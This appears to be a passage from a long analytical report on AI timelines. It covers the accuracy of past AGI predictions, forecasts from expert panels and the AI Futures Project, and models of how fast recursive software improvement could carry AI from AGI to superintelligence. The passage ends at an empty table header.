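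OpenAI set this target, defined it and judged whether it had met it. It used another AI system to assess whether its agents had succeeded at researchers' tasks, and it left out the cases where the outcome was unclear. The informal evidence is more persuasive. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had run into trouble. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Researchers would be unlikely to give up human help if the agents were bad at fixing experiments, which is much of what an intern does.

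Lists of missed deadlines also tend to leave out predictions that were too pessimistic. A prediction that something will happen "by 2025" can fail in 2025, but a prediction of "around 2054" can't be listed as a miss for decades, and never will be if the event happens in 2026. Only one entry in Keenable's collection was too pessimistic. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that computers could not play competent chess, and lost to one in 1967. Because of this bias, the shortage of such entries is little evidence that people overestimate AI.

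### A forecast of 2054

In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences answered a survey about future milestones. One milestone was solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. Todd reports that the researchers' median date for this was about 2054.

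In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). The proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The researchers had expected a wait of about 30 years, but it took less than two. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to another of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Nobody had formally validated it when Todd wrote in October, and Live Science's *'Predatory behavior': Elite mathematicians clash over OpenAI's 'solution' to million-dollar math problem* reports a dispute over it.

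One early success does not prove a median forecast wrong, but other forecasters who were asked later, with more evidence, also underestimated the pace of progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that its median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040. Sarma and colleagues note that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 81% and another quarter at 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027, a forecast he calls "woefully off".

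Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has a median forecast of December 2035 from 17 forecasters, but a solution counts only if an AI worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal published the result. Alpöge worked with Claude, so his proof might not count even after a journal publishes it.

Mathematicians were surprised too. After OpenAI announced solutions to hundreds of open problems in October, Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their first responses. Tim Santens found the results "almost unbelievable" and said he had thought one of them "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote that he was "stunned", and he recognized one of his own favourite techniques in the solutions to two unrelated problems.

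Todd attributes his own miss to expecting a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. That expectation was reasonable, and many well-informed people shared it. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may attract those who are most hopeful about their field. Even with any such bias, the respondents' predictions about mathematics were much too cautious.

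### How closely events have followed *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* can be tested more fully than any single prediction because it describes what its authors expected in each period, with numbers for much of it. Their own review, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that by the end of 2025 events were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, 12 months of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months in reality.

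Accuracy varied widely among the predictions summarised by the single figure. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. The authors expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. They imagined a leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the real lead was two months at most.

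The average also depends on the method. The group averaged its 15 predictions by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging them individually gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The group preferred the lower figures because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which it thought less important than what AI systems could do.

By mid-2026 the pace had picked up to roughly 70–90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the same group. Revenue was now far ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd reports that Anthropic was earning around $65 billion a year by then. The scenario was less accurate about China. It had the government merging the country's AI projects by about the middle of 2026, but the group thinks it would probably have heard if that had happened. The scenario's largest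 numerical error was about how prominent AI would become in the public's mind.

A pace somewhat below 100% is about what the authors should have expected, because the scenario used their most likely dates, which were earlier than their medians. Todd considers the scenario one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. But it scored only 17% on how much AI speeds up AI research, the quantity that matters most to its second half. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, one of the authors explained that the score was low mostly because the group had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up at the start. This is a fair explanation, but it means they were wrong about how much AI was already speeding up research when they wrote. The scenario's dramatic events come in 2027 and follow from that speed-up, so a good score on revenue in 2026 does little to support them.

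### Money and receding dates

Intelligibberish states the most common objection to the leaders' forecasts: "They're marketing." Every prediction brings headlines and investment, and a leader whose prediction fails can make another.

AI companies do have a financial incentive to give early dates, but the record suggests that money is not the main cause. If it were, people with no shares to sell should have been more accurate, and in Todd's comparison they were less accurate. The AI Futures Project, which does not sell AI models, also erred on the early side, by an amount that Todd's rule would easily cover. Another reason heads of AI companies give early dates is that people who expect AGI soon are more likely to start or join such a company, and they would give early dates even if nobody were investing.

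Money may have more influence on which predictions leaders make and how they describe them afterwards. A failed prediction about "code" looks nearly correct once it is narrowed to "code at Anthropic". OpenAI chose a target it could define itself. A reader can allow for this by holding leaders to their original words and multiplying their short deadlines by up to three. Over these 18 months, a reader who ignored the forecasts altogether would have relied on people who were less accurate.

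The other common objection is that AGI is always predicted to be the same number of years away. This is roughly true of Musk's predictions. According to Intelligibberish, he has predicted AGI "within the next year" for several years running, moving the date twelve months later each January. By March 2026, his prediction was the end of 2026. Because the date keeps moving, his forecasts give no information about when AGI will come.

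Amodei's record is mixed. *The case for AGI by 2030* compared two of his statements. In 2023 he thought that a system which seemed like a generally well-educated person over an hour's conversation could be two or three years away. Later he expected powerful AI, possibly by 2026 or 2027. The wait was similar in both forecasts, but the later target is far harder, and many users of today's chatbots would say that the earlier one has already been met. His date for powerful AI is a better test because the target hasn't changed. Since early 2025 that date has slipped by about a year relative to Anthropic's written forecast, and not at all relative to his own looser range.

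Across the field, the expected wait for AGI has shrunk much faster than the passage of time alone would explain. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that researchers' median date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard of the 2024 essay of that name by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, estimates that expert medians moved from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. This estimate is only approximate because the underlying forecasts use different definitions. It implies that the expected wait fell from about 40 years to about seven, whereas the wait would have stayed at about 40 if the predicted date had simply receded as time passed.

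### From benchmarks to a date

The record gives good reason to expect benchmark scores to keep rising quickly over the next year or so. People who predicted a slowdown in the past 18 months were mostly wrong. The record is much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive because, as with scaling laws, someone still has to decide what score would be enough to count as AGI.

The time horizon reached three hours in April 2026. If, for illustration, it doubles every four months, it would reach 40 hours, a working week, in mid-2027 and 2,000 hours, a working year, in mid-2029. Two people who agree on this trend can therefore differ by two years about when AGI will arrive, depending on which horizon they count as AGI. If doubling takes six months, the horizon would reach a working year around the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project faces the same problem with a lesser milestone, an AI that a leading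 lab would rather keep than its human programmers. It is unsure what time horizon that would require, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and now gives more weight to estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers.

Benchmarks also leave out much of what people do at work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that AI researchers have to choose between research directions, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for an experiment to finish. A model can match experts on science questions without being able to do any of this. That may be why forecasters were so wrong about test scores but right that the economy would carry on much as before. The gap between test scores and real work could still close quickly. Todd expected a similar gap in mathematics, between answering hard questions and finding new ideas, but it turned out to be small.

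Todd's rule for company leaders is also based on short predictions. If it held for longer ones, Hassabis's prediction of two to three years, counted from October 2026, would become two to nine years, or late 2028 to late 2035. Nobody has yet been able to test the rule over a period that long.

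## What forecasters outside the labs expect

People outside the frontier labs disagree about when AGI will arrive far more than the labs' leaders do. The median forecast from one expert panel is around 2050. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, gives AGI a roughly even chance of arriving before 2028.

### Panels and crowds

The date of 2050 comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute polled its standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, industry leaders and superforecasters about AGI. Under its demanding definition, the system must be commercially available and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. It may cost no more than five times as much as the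 human labour it replaces.

Panelists estimated the chance that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system existed, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it did happen, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, but expected it in 2047.

People who quote 2050 often drop the "if". Allowing for the 20% chance that it does not happen this century, the chance of AGI by 2050 is roughly

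0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, or 40%,

and the chance does not reach 50% until about 2057. By the same arithmetic, the chance by 2039 is about 20%. (These figures are approximate, because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people.) So the panel's forecast is later than it sounds, yet it still leaves about one chance in five that AGI arrives within 13 years.

The panel expects AI to matter a great deal before then. The institute used a ten-level scale of technologies' importance devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that by 2040 AI would rank with electricity, and another 35% that it would rank with agriculture or higher. The second figure is well above the chance they gave AGI, so some of them seem to expect that much change from systems that wouldn't meet the institute's definition of AGI.

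Sarma and colleagues report that the dates experts give in surveys for the same milestone can shift by 10 to 15 years depending on how the question is worded.

Users of Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that by 2025 the expected wait on the site's AGI questions had fallen from 50 years to about five, even where the question required some skill with robots. That points to around 2030, close to what the labs' leaders say. Users choose which questions to answer, and people who already take AGI seriously may be more likely to pick these. A system could also pass all the tests set by these questions without being able to do every office job.

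### The AI Futures Project's new date

On 10 November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast sharply earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually every task before 2028.

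Three months earlier, they had expected much slower progress. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave their medians for an easier milestone, an AI that could replace a lab's programmers. Kokotajlo's was November 2027, Halstead's January 2029 and Lifland's January 2030. Lifland now expects the harder milestone at least two years earlier than he then expected the easier one.

The main reason is a report that METR published on 5 November. METR had spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year on a combined index of test scores, up from about 15, or 1.9 times the earlier pace. It guessed that AI's own contribution now explained about 80% of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that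 AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, because 80% of the 0.9 increase in pace is about 0.7. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

Both inputs are uncertain. The 1.9 ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 when METR varied its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, and the 80% is an acknowledged guess. METR also concluded that growth in training compute did not explain the faster pace, but the public version of the report omits the evidence for this.

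In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first largely endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. He points out that METR did not rule out growth in experimental compute, the chips on which researchers try out ideas before a big training run. In one model he cites, doubling this compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24, with no extra help from AI. He thinks it extremely likely that experimental compute has grown faster than its trend, because a company whose researchers become more productive would want to give them more chips, but he does not say how much faster. He also notes that Google DeepMind has caught up in public releases, which is odd if better internal AI gives OpenAI and Anthropic a decisive advantage.

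His argument weakens the 80% figure more than the 1.9 figure. Anthropic's models may be improving almost twice as fast, but if the cause is mostly chips, that improvement will not produce further improvement in the way the 2027 forecast requires.

The 2034 date widely cited as evidence that Kokotajlo now expects AGI later is an old forecast for superintelligence. It appears in the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, from January 2026. The article also puts autonomous coding in the early 2030s, but Kokotajlo's own median for that was late 2029, and by April he had moved it to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

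### How extrapolation works and where it breaks

The AI Futures Project gets its dates mainly by extending trends, and its simplest method needs only three numbers. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made the labs' programmers twice as fast, that the gain was doubling every five months, and that an AI able to replace them would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. A speed-up of 1 means no help at all, so the gain is the speed-up minus one. It has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings:

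4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The forecast date is more sensitive to some inputs than others. Raising the target from 20 to 32, the figure in the group's full model, adds less than four months. Shortening the doubling time to 3.5 months, as surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest after a correction, brings the date forward to November 2027. If the speed-up in August was really 1.2, the date moves back to May 2029.

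Nobody has a good estimate of the current speed-up from AI. A METR study measured a factor of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thinks this is too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 in an April survey, and by October some were reporting as much as 12 in informal Slack polls. Tadepalli tests such numbers by asking how many researchers a company would give up to keep its AI. He calculates that if AI made researchers seven times faster, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of them to losing its best models. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and their median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure understates the total speed-up, because OpenAI's question compared its newest AI with an older model instead of with no AI, but it is still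 far below 12.

A trend can also change while forecasters are extrapolating it. Ryan Greenblatt (2025) reported in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that METR's time horizon doubled about every 210 days over the long run, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Over a year, doubling every 210 days multiplies the horizon by 3.3 and doubling every 135 days multiplies it by 6.5, so a forecast based on the long-run rate would have been too low by a factor of about two.

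The AI Futures Project also extrapolates revenue. Anthropic's has grown about tenfold a year for several years, and two more years at that rate would take it from $65 billion a year to $6.5 trillion, more than the annual output of any country except the United States and China. The group therefore assumes that growth will slow, but it has to guess by how much.

In November the group used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

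| What the method extends | Resulting date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing promising experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Extra speed-up per point on an index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Staff's own reports of how much faster they work | Mid-2028 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

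The dates are close together, but they rely heavily on one year of data from one company, Anthropic. If that year was unusual, most of the dates are wrong for the same reason. In August, Kokotajlo had gained some confidence because three methods agreed, though he had chosen the inputs for all three. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its members may have unconsciously picked numbers that fitted what they already believed.

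Sarma and colleagues find similar weaknesses across the field. Leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because the best systems score close to the maximum, and test questions leak into training data. Few outsiders have checked the most influential forecasting models. Sarma and colleagues recommend that forecasters be independent of the companies whose future they predict, which is hard when the best data are inside those companies. AI models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic wrote most of the study's first draft. The researchers are somewhat reassured that surveys, markets and models have all moved towards earlier dates. That agreement would be weaker evidence if the same benchmark results caused all three shifts.

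### Anthropic's staff and the public

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's study of its own employees and the public, found that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. According to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, 1,334 staff and 10,980 adults answered mostly the same questions in August 2026.

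A single great discovery is a much lower bar than the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, three months after the survey, was an achievement of Nobel Prize rank, although mathematics has no Nobel. The questions about people's own jobs are closer to AGI. More than half of the staff thought AI could handle at least 80% of their current work by 2030, while only 5% of American workers thought so about their own jobs.

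The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected more people to lose their jobs. The groups differed most in what they had seen AI do for them. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff.

That experience is real, but it comes from unusual work. Programming suits AI better than most jobs do, and Anthropic's employees have early access to its best models. People who doubted AI's promise were also less likely to join the company. When the researchers put each person's answers into an economic model, the median employee's answers implied US growth of 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference. Much of the staff's optimism about the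 economy therefore depends on other people's work speeding up as much as theirs has.

### Why labs and panels are twenty years apart

The labs' leaders mostly expect AGI between now and 2030, about twenty years before the panel's median. Part of the gap comes from the panel's stricter milestone. Altman's date refers to an internal system that OpenAI would call AGI, whereas the panel's system has to be on sale, beat strong professionals in every office job and convince most of the panel. Legg estimated that "minimal" and "full" AGI would be three to six years apart. The panel's cost limit probably adds little to the gap. If costs keep falling fourfold a year, as Amodei estimated, a system that costs 80 times as much as a person would take two years to reach the panel's limit of five times as much.

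Together, these conditions might add five or ten years. They can't plausibly add twenty, because the AI Futures Project sets at least as high a standard of ability and still gives a 35–65% chance that AI will meet it before 2028.

Expected economic bottlenecks explain some of the rest. Slow adoption shouldn't directly affect the panel's date, since the definition doesn't require anyone to buy the system, but a shortage of data could affect it. As Tadepalli explains, many people with late timelines think AI will automate AI research and then stall, because learning other kinds of work requires data from outside AI research. A lab can't rerun a company merger overnight the way it can a programming problem. Forecasters who expected the economy to change slowly have been about right so far, which counts in favour of this view but is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do.

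Slow updating also plays a part, as is clear from the panel's forecasts of time horizons. When the survey opened, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. This implies a doubling about every seven months, in line with the long-run trend. But the median expert didn't give even odds of reaching eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, so the doubling time would have to jump to more than two years as soon as 2026 ended. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

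The panel also answered before the autumn's mathematical proofs and METR's report on Anthropic. AI researchers once moved their median forecast 13 years earlier between two annual surveys, and a revision of that size would move the panel's date from 2050 to 2037. Forecasters can also overreact. Tadepalli thinks many did in November, and the AI Futures Project has moved its dates later and then earlier again within about a year.

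Still, forecasters would not all agree on a date even if they updated better. Superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks by 2028, two years before the experts did, yet they put AGI at 2047. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts to disagreement between people and the rest to each person's own uncertainty. Even the AI Futures Project's members, who share a model and talk constantly, disagreed widely in August. Kokotajlo was 90% confident that AI would be able to replace a lab's programmers by April 2030, while Lifland's date for the same level of confidence was October 2070.

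In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute and METR looked for the source of such disagreements by asking eight experts and ten superforecasters what would follow from each of several hypothetical results. METR (2025) explains that people disagreed about what measurements of AI's research ability implied, with some expecting automated AI research to transform the economy and others doubting it. METR's later findings at Anthropic do not settle that dispute, because they concern only AI research. Someone who thinks that skill at AI research will quickly carry over to law, medicine and management can reasonably treat them as evidence for AGI within two years, but anyone who expects each field to need its own slowly gathered data has much less reason to move from 2050.

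## How long from AGI to superintelligence

Superintelligence could come months or decades after AGI, so it could still be far off even if AGI arrives early. The labs have said much less about this gap than about AGI itself.

### What the labs have said

In the October 2025 livestream where OpenAI set its March 2028 goal for an automated researcher, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said it was "possible that deep learning systems are less than a decade away" from superintelligence. (Deep learning is the technique behind all the leading AI models.) His statement is consistent with a probability of 5% or 95%. Altman was firmer that December, on the company's tenth anniversary. The Decoder reported his prediction that OpenAI would likely build a superintelligence within ten years, so by the end of 2035.

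Later statements, including Altman's inconsistent ones about the singularity, have not made this interval more precise. Pachocki's *An Alien Mind* (September 2026) gives no date for superintelligence. He strongly expects that progress could continue at its present speed until AI systems are improving themselves, and he expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones. He forecasts continued progress, but not how far it will go.

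At Google DeepMind, Legg gave odds for minimal AGI and an interval for the step to full AGI, but *From AGI to ASI*, which he co-wrote with Genewein and others, gives no date for superintelligence. They ask whether the world faces "explosive technological transformations over months, or slow shifts over the next decades", and conclude that nobody can yet tell. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, also gives no dates. It describes three futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people choose its direction, or AI builds its own successors. Favaro and Clark think Anthropic is probably heading for the second, and that the third could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

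Some of the vagueness comes from the definitions. Pachocki described superintelligence as systems "smarter than all of us on a large number of critical axes", and a person who counts mathematics and programming as critical axes could argue that it is close. Genewein and colleagues at DeepMind set a much higher standard, a system that beats tens of thousands of experts working for ten years. Yet Anthropic's "powerful AI" might meet even that standard as soon as it exists. Twenty thousand experts working for ten years put in 200,000 years of work. A million copies of a Nobel-level model, each running at ten times human speed, would put in as much in about a week. If the work could be divided among them, Anthropic's powerful AI would already be superintelligence by DeepMind's definition. But a lot of hard work can't be divided, because one step has to finish before anyone knows what the next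 one is. And DeepMind's AGI, which is about as good as the median person, would have to improve much more to meet the standard.

### How the feedback loop works

The case for a short wait rests mostly on recursive self-improvement. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe a version in which AI improves only software and the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. This version could move fastest because a lab can put a better model to work on research almost at once, whereas better chips need factories that take years to build. Pachocki and Clark are co-authors, so the paper is about as close as senior people at the labs have come to publishing an estimate of how long takeoff would take.

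The loop starts when AI can do AI research as well as the experts, at about today's running costs. Chan and colleagues estimate the size of that AI workforce. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. On one set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day would supply the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of people the frontier companies employ.

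These AI researchers improve the software. If they double its efficiency, the same chips can run twice as many of them, and the larger workforce should find the next improvement sooner. But they find the easy improvements first, so the next one takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on which effect is stronger.

Economists capture the balance in a number called r. It is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. Suppose r is 2. Then total effort has to grow by a factor of only 2^(1/2), or about 1.41, for quality to double once, and each doubling costs 1.41 times as much effort as the one before. The workforce, meanwhile, is twice as large. So each doubling takes

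1.41 ÷ 2 ≈ 0.71

times as long as the previous one. If the first takes six months, the next two take 4.2 and 3.0 months. Now suppose r is 0.5. Each doubling costs four times as much effort as the last, the workforce is still only twice as large, and the six months become 12 and then 24. The general rule is that each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before it. At r = 1 the two effects cancel and the pace stays constant.

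Small differences in r become enormous if the loop runs for long enough. These are the times the formula gives when the first doubling takes six months:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Two doublings in all (4-fold) | Ten doublings in all (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 months | 3.0 months | 10 months | 20 months |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 4.8 months | 11 months | 3 years |
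| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 8.5 months | 13 months | 12 years |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months | 500 years |

The 500-year figure is not a realistic forecast, because if r were 0.5 the loop would fade and further progress would come from more and better chips, as much of it does now. In the top row, where r = 2, the doubling time shrinks so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20.5 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes quality would become infinite. He treats the prediction as a sign that something the model leaves out must become dominant before then.

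### Estimates of r and of the length of takeoff

Chan and colleagues rely on estimates from an article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill for the research group Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill looked at past progress in three subfields of AI and found central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold. The 90% intervals are very wide, running from 0.7 to 2.1, from 0.4 to 2.7 and from 1.1 to 3.2, so only the third excludes a loop that fades.

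Chan and colleagues use the averages to calculate how quickly AI progress would accelerate. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is roughly how long software improvements now take to double the efficiency of training. Each later doubling would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, AI would be progressing more than ten times as fast as today, and a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

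The formula in the previous section assumes that twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, but in the averages that Chan and colleagues use, they make it about 2.6 times as fast. That is unusually high. According to Ord, the usual assumption is a factor of two at most, because people working at the same time get in one another's way. Chan and colleagues themselves list duplicated effort among the things that would slow the loop. Using a factor of two while keeping r at its average of about 1.4 lengthens the 17 months to 23. Using a factor of two while keeping their figure for how quickly ideas get harder to find lowers r to 0.99, and then the pace doesn't increase at all. The effect of adding researchers is hard to separate from the effect of ideas getting harder to find in the historical data, so 17 months is one plausible answer among many.

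Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting people who had published papers in a subfield, which is a crude proxy. Their data also come from years when labs were buying chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from hardware. Pachocki's account of AI progress strengthens this worry. He sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that labs make on the way to larger computers, and says that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute. If so, r would be lower in a loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Other errors make the estimates of r too low. Most estimates leave out gains that labs make after a model's main training, and a cleverer researcher may be worth more than any number of extra copies.

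Eth and Davidson (2025) had already concluded that the loop could overcome diminishing returns, in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, written for the research organisation Forethought. Many AI researchers find something similar plausible. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues. More than half of the respondents thought it at least as likely as not that technology would be advancing over ten times as fast within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. The question concerned technology in general, however, and the same respondents did not expect AI to reach that level until 2047.

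Ord points out that when quality means efficiency, the model's loop produces more AI workers, not cleverer ones, so "labour explosion" would be a better name than "intelligence explosion". He regards the model as a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also choose to work on making their successors more intelligent. But a thousand times as many competent researchers could do a great deal and still miss an idea that none of them is able to have, so a lower bound on the number of workers can't be used to predict when any of them will become superintelligent.

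### Chips, training runs and other brakes

A shortage of chips for experiments could hold the loop back. This looks like the most serious of the objections, because by assumption the loop has plenty of researchers but a fixed number of chips. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu which suggests that a software-only explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient algorithms would not solve this, because they would also make the largest runs more effective, and experiments would have to grow to match. But labs can already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get much better at this. Nobody outside the labs has the data to tell whether experiments have to grow with the largest runs.

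Training takes time as well as chips. A frontier training run can last three months or more, so a lab that retrained from scratch for each generation would get at most four generations a year, however clever its researchers were. In the top row of the table, the fifth doubling takes a month and a half. To keep pace, the lab would have to fit two doublings into each generation, then four, then eight. Eth and Davidson think workarounds could still allow a runaway loop. For example, labs can improve a model repeatedly after its main training, and more efficient methods would shorten the main training too.

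Ord bases his whole analysis on this delay, which he calls the generation time. He proves that progress can reach infinity in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which is impossible for physical machines. His proof doesn't rule out another kind of growth he describes, which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. In this case, quality is squared in each equal stretch of time, so it goes from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. For people living through such growth, the fact that it never becomes infinite would probably not matter.

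Data may affect what kind of superintelligence results more than when it arrives. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the present rate of progress past 2028. Models can overcome this shortage in fields where a computer can check the answers, as Hassabis noted of mathematics and programming. AI research is largely such a field, since an agent can change a training method and see whether the model improves, but biology mostly isn't. The loop could therefore produce systems far beyond any human at mathematics, programming and AI research that are only moderately good at running a clinical trial. Such systems might be superintelligent by Pachocki's definition but not by DeepMind's, and the remaining abilities could take a long time to develop.

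The physical limits to AI progress may be a long way off. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, estimate that each feedback loop they consider could raise effective compute (chips multiplied by the efficiency of the software) by 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before it met a physical limit. Twenty orders of magnitude is about 66 doublings. They also argue that if the software loop stalled, AI could still speed up chip design, and eventually the whole chain of factories and power stations, though those loops would start more slowly. But a lab could run out of inputs to buy long before it reached physical limits, and Anthropic mentions chip fabrication and the electricity grid as possible constraints.

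*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, among those who expect diminishing returns or more basic constraints to prevent AI from suddenly advancing beyond human understanding. Rendall and colleagues count a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad as perhaps one of the two strongest skeptical pieces. Chan and colleagues agree that r must eventually fall below 1. The dispute is about how much improvement comes first. Past data on r can't settle this because they cover only the progress labs have already made.

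AI would keep improving after AGI even without any feedback loop. Genewein and colleagues multiply three annual trends from the past decade: chip performance per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips grows 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency triples.

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11

They round this down to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by 10 billion, though spending can't keep growing like that for long. They do not know how much more capable this would make AI. If each equal step in ability needs ten times as much compute as the last, AI would advance one step a year, and superintelligence might be decades away. If ability grows in proportion to compute, superintelligence would come much sooner.

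### How much AI already speeds up AI research

Labs are now partway into the loop, so their records offer some direct evidence. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In March Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview, then its best model, with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much.

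Anthropic says eight times the code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and it expects the true figure behind the survey was somewhat below four. In July METR (2026) suggested several reasons why so much code might produce so little extra research. AI may use more than twice as many lines as a person to do the same job. It speeds people up most, perhaps more than 20-fold, on code that nobody would have bothered to write before and that may be only 5–20% as valuable. Researchers may also write code with AI because it is fun.

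A researcher who really does work four times as fast still has to wait for experiments to run. Anthropic's system card for Mythos put the effect on its overall research and development at "well short of" a doubling. How far short depends on how much faster people must work before AI progress itself doubles in speed, and the guesses differ by more than a factor of ten. METR's was about 3.5 times as fast. Anthropic thought it would take roughly ten times the gain it was seeing, or about 40. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive, I would radically shorten my timelines* disputes this, guesses about five, and reads the AI Futures Project's model as implying about eight. The right-hand column below applies each guess to the survey's answer of four, on the simple assumption that progress rises as a fixed power of people's speed:

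| Whose guess | How much faster staff must work to double the pace of progress | Pace of progress if staff work 4 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
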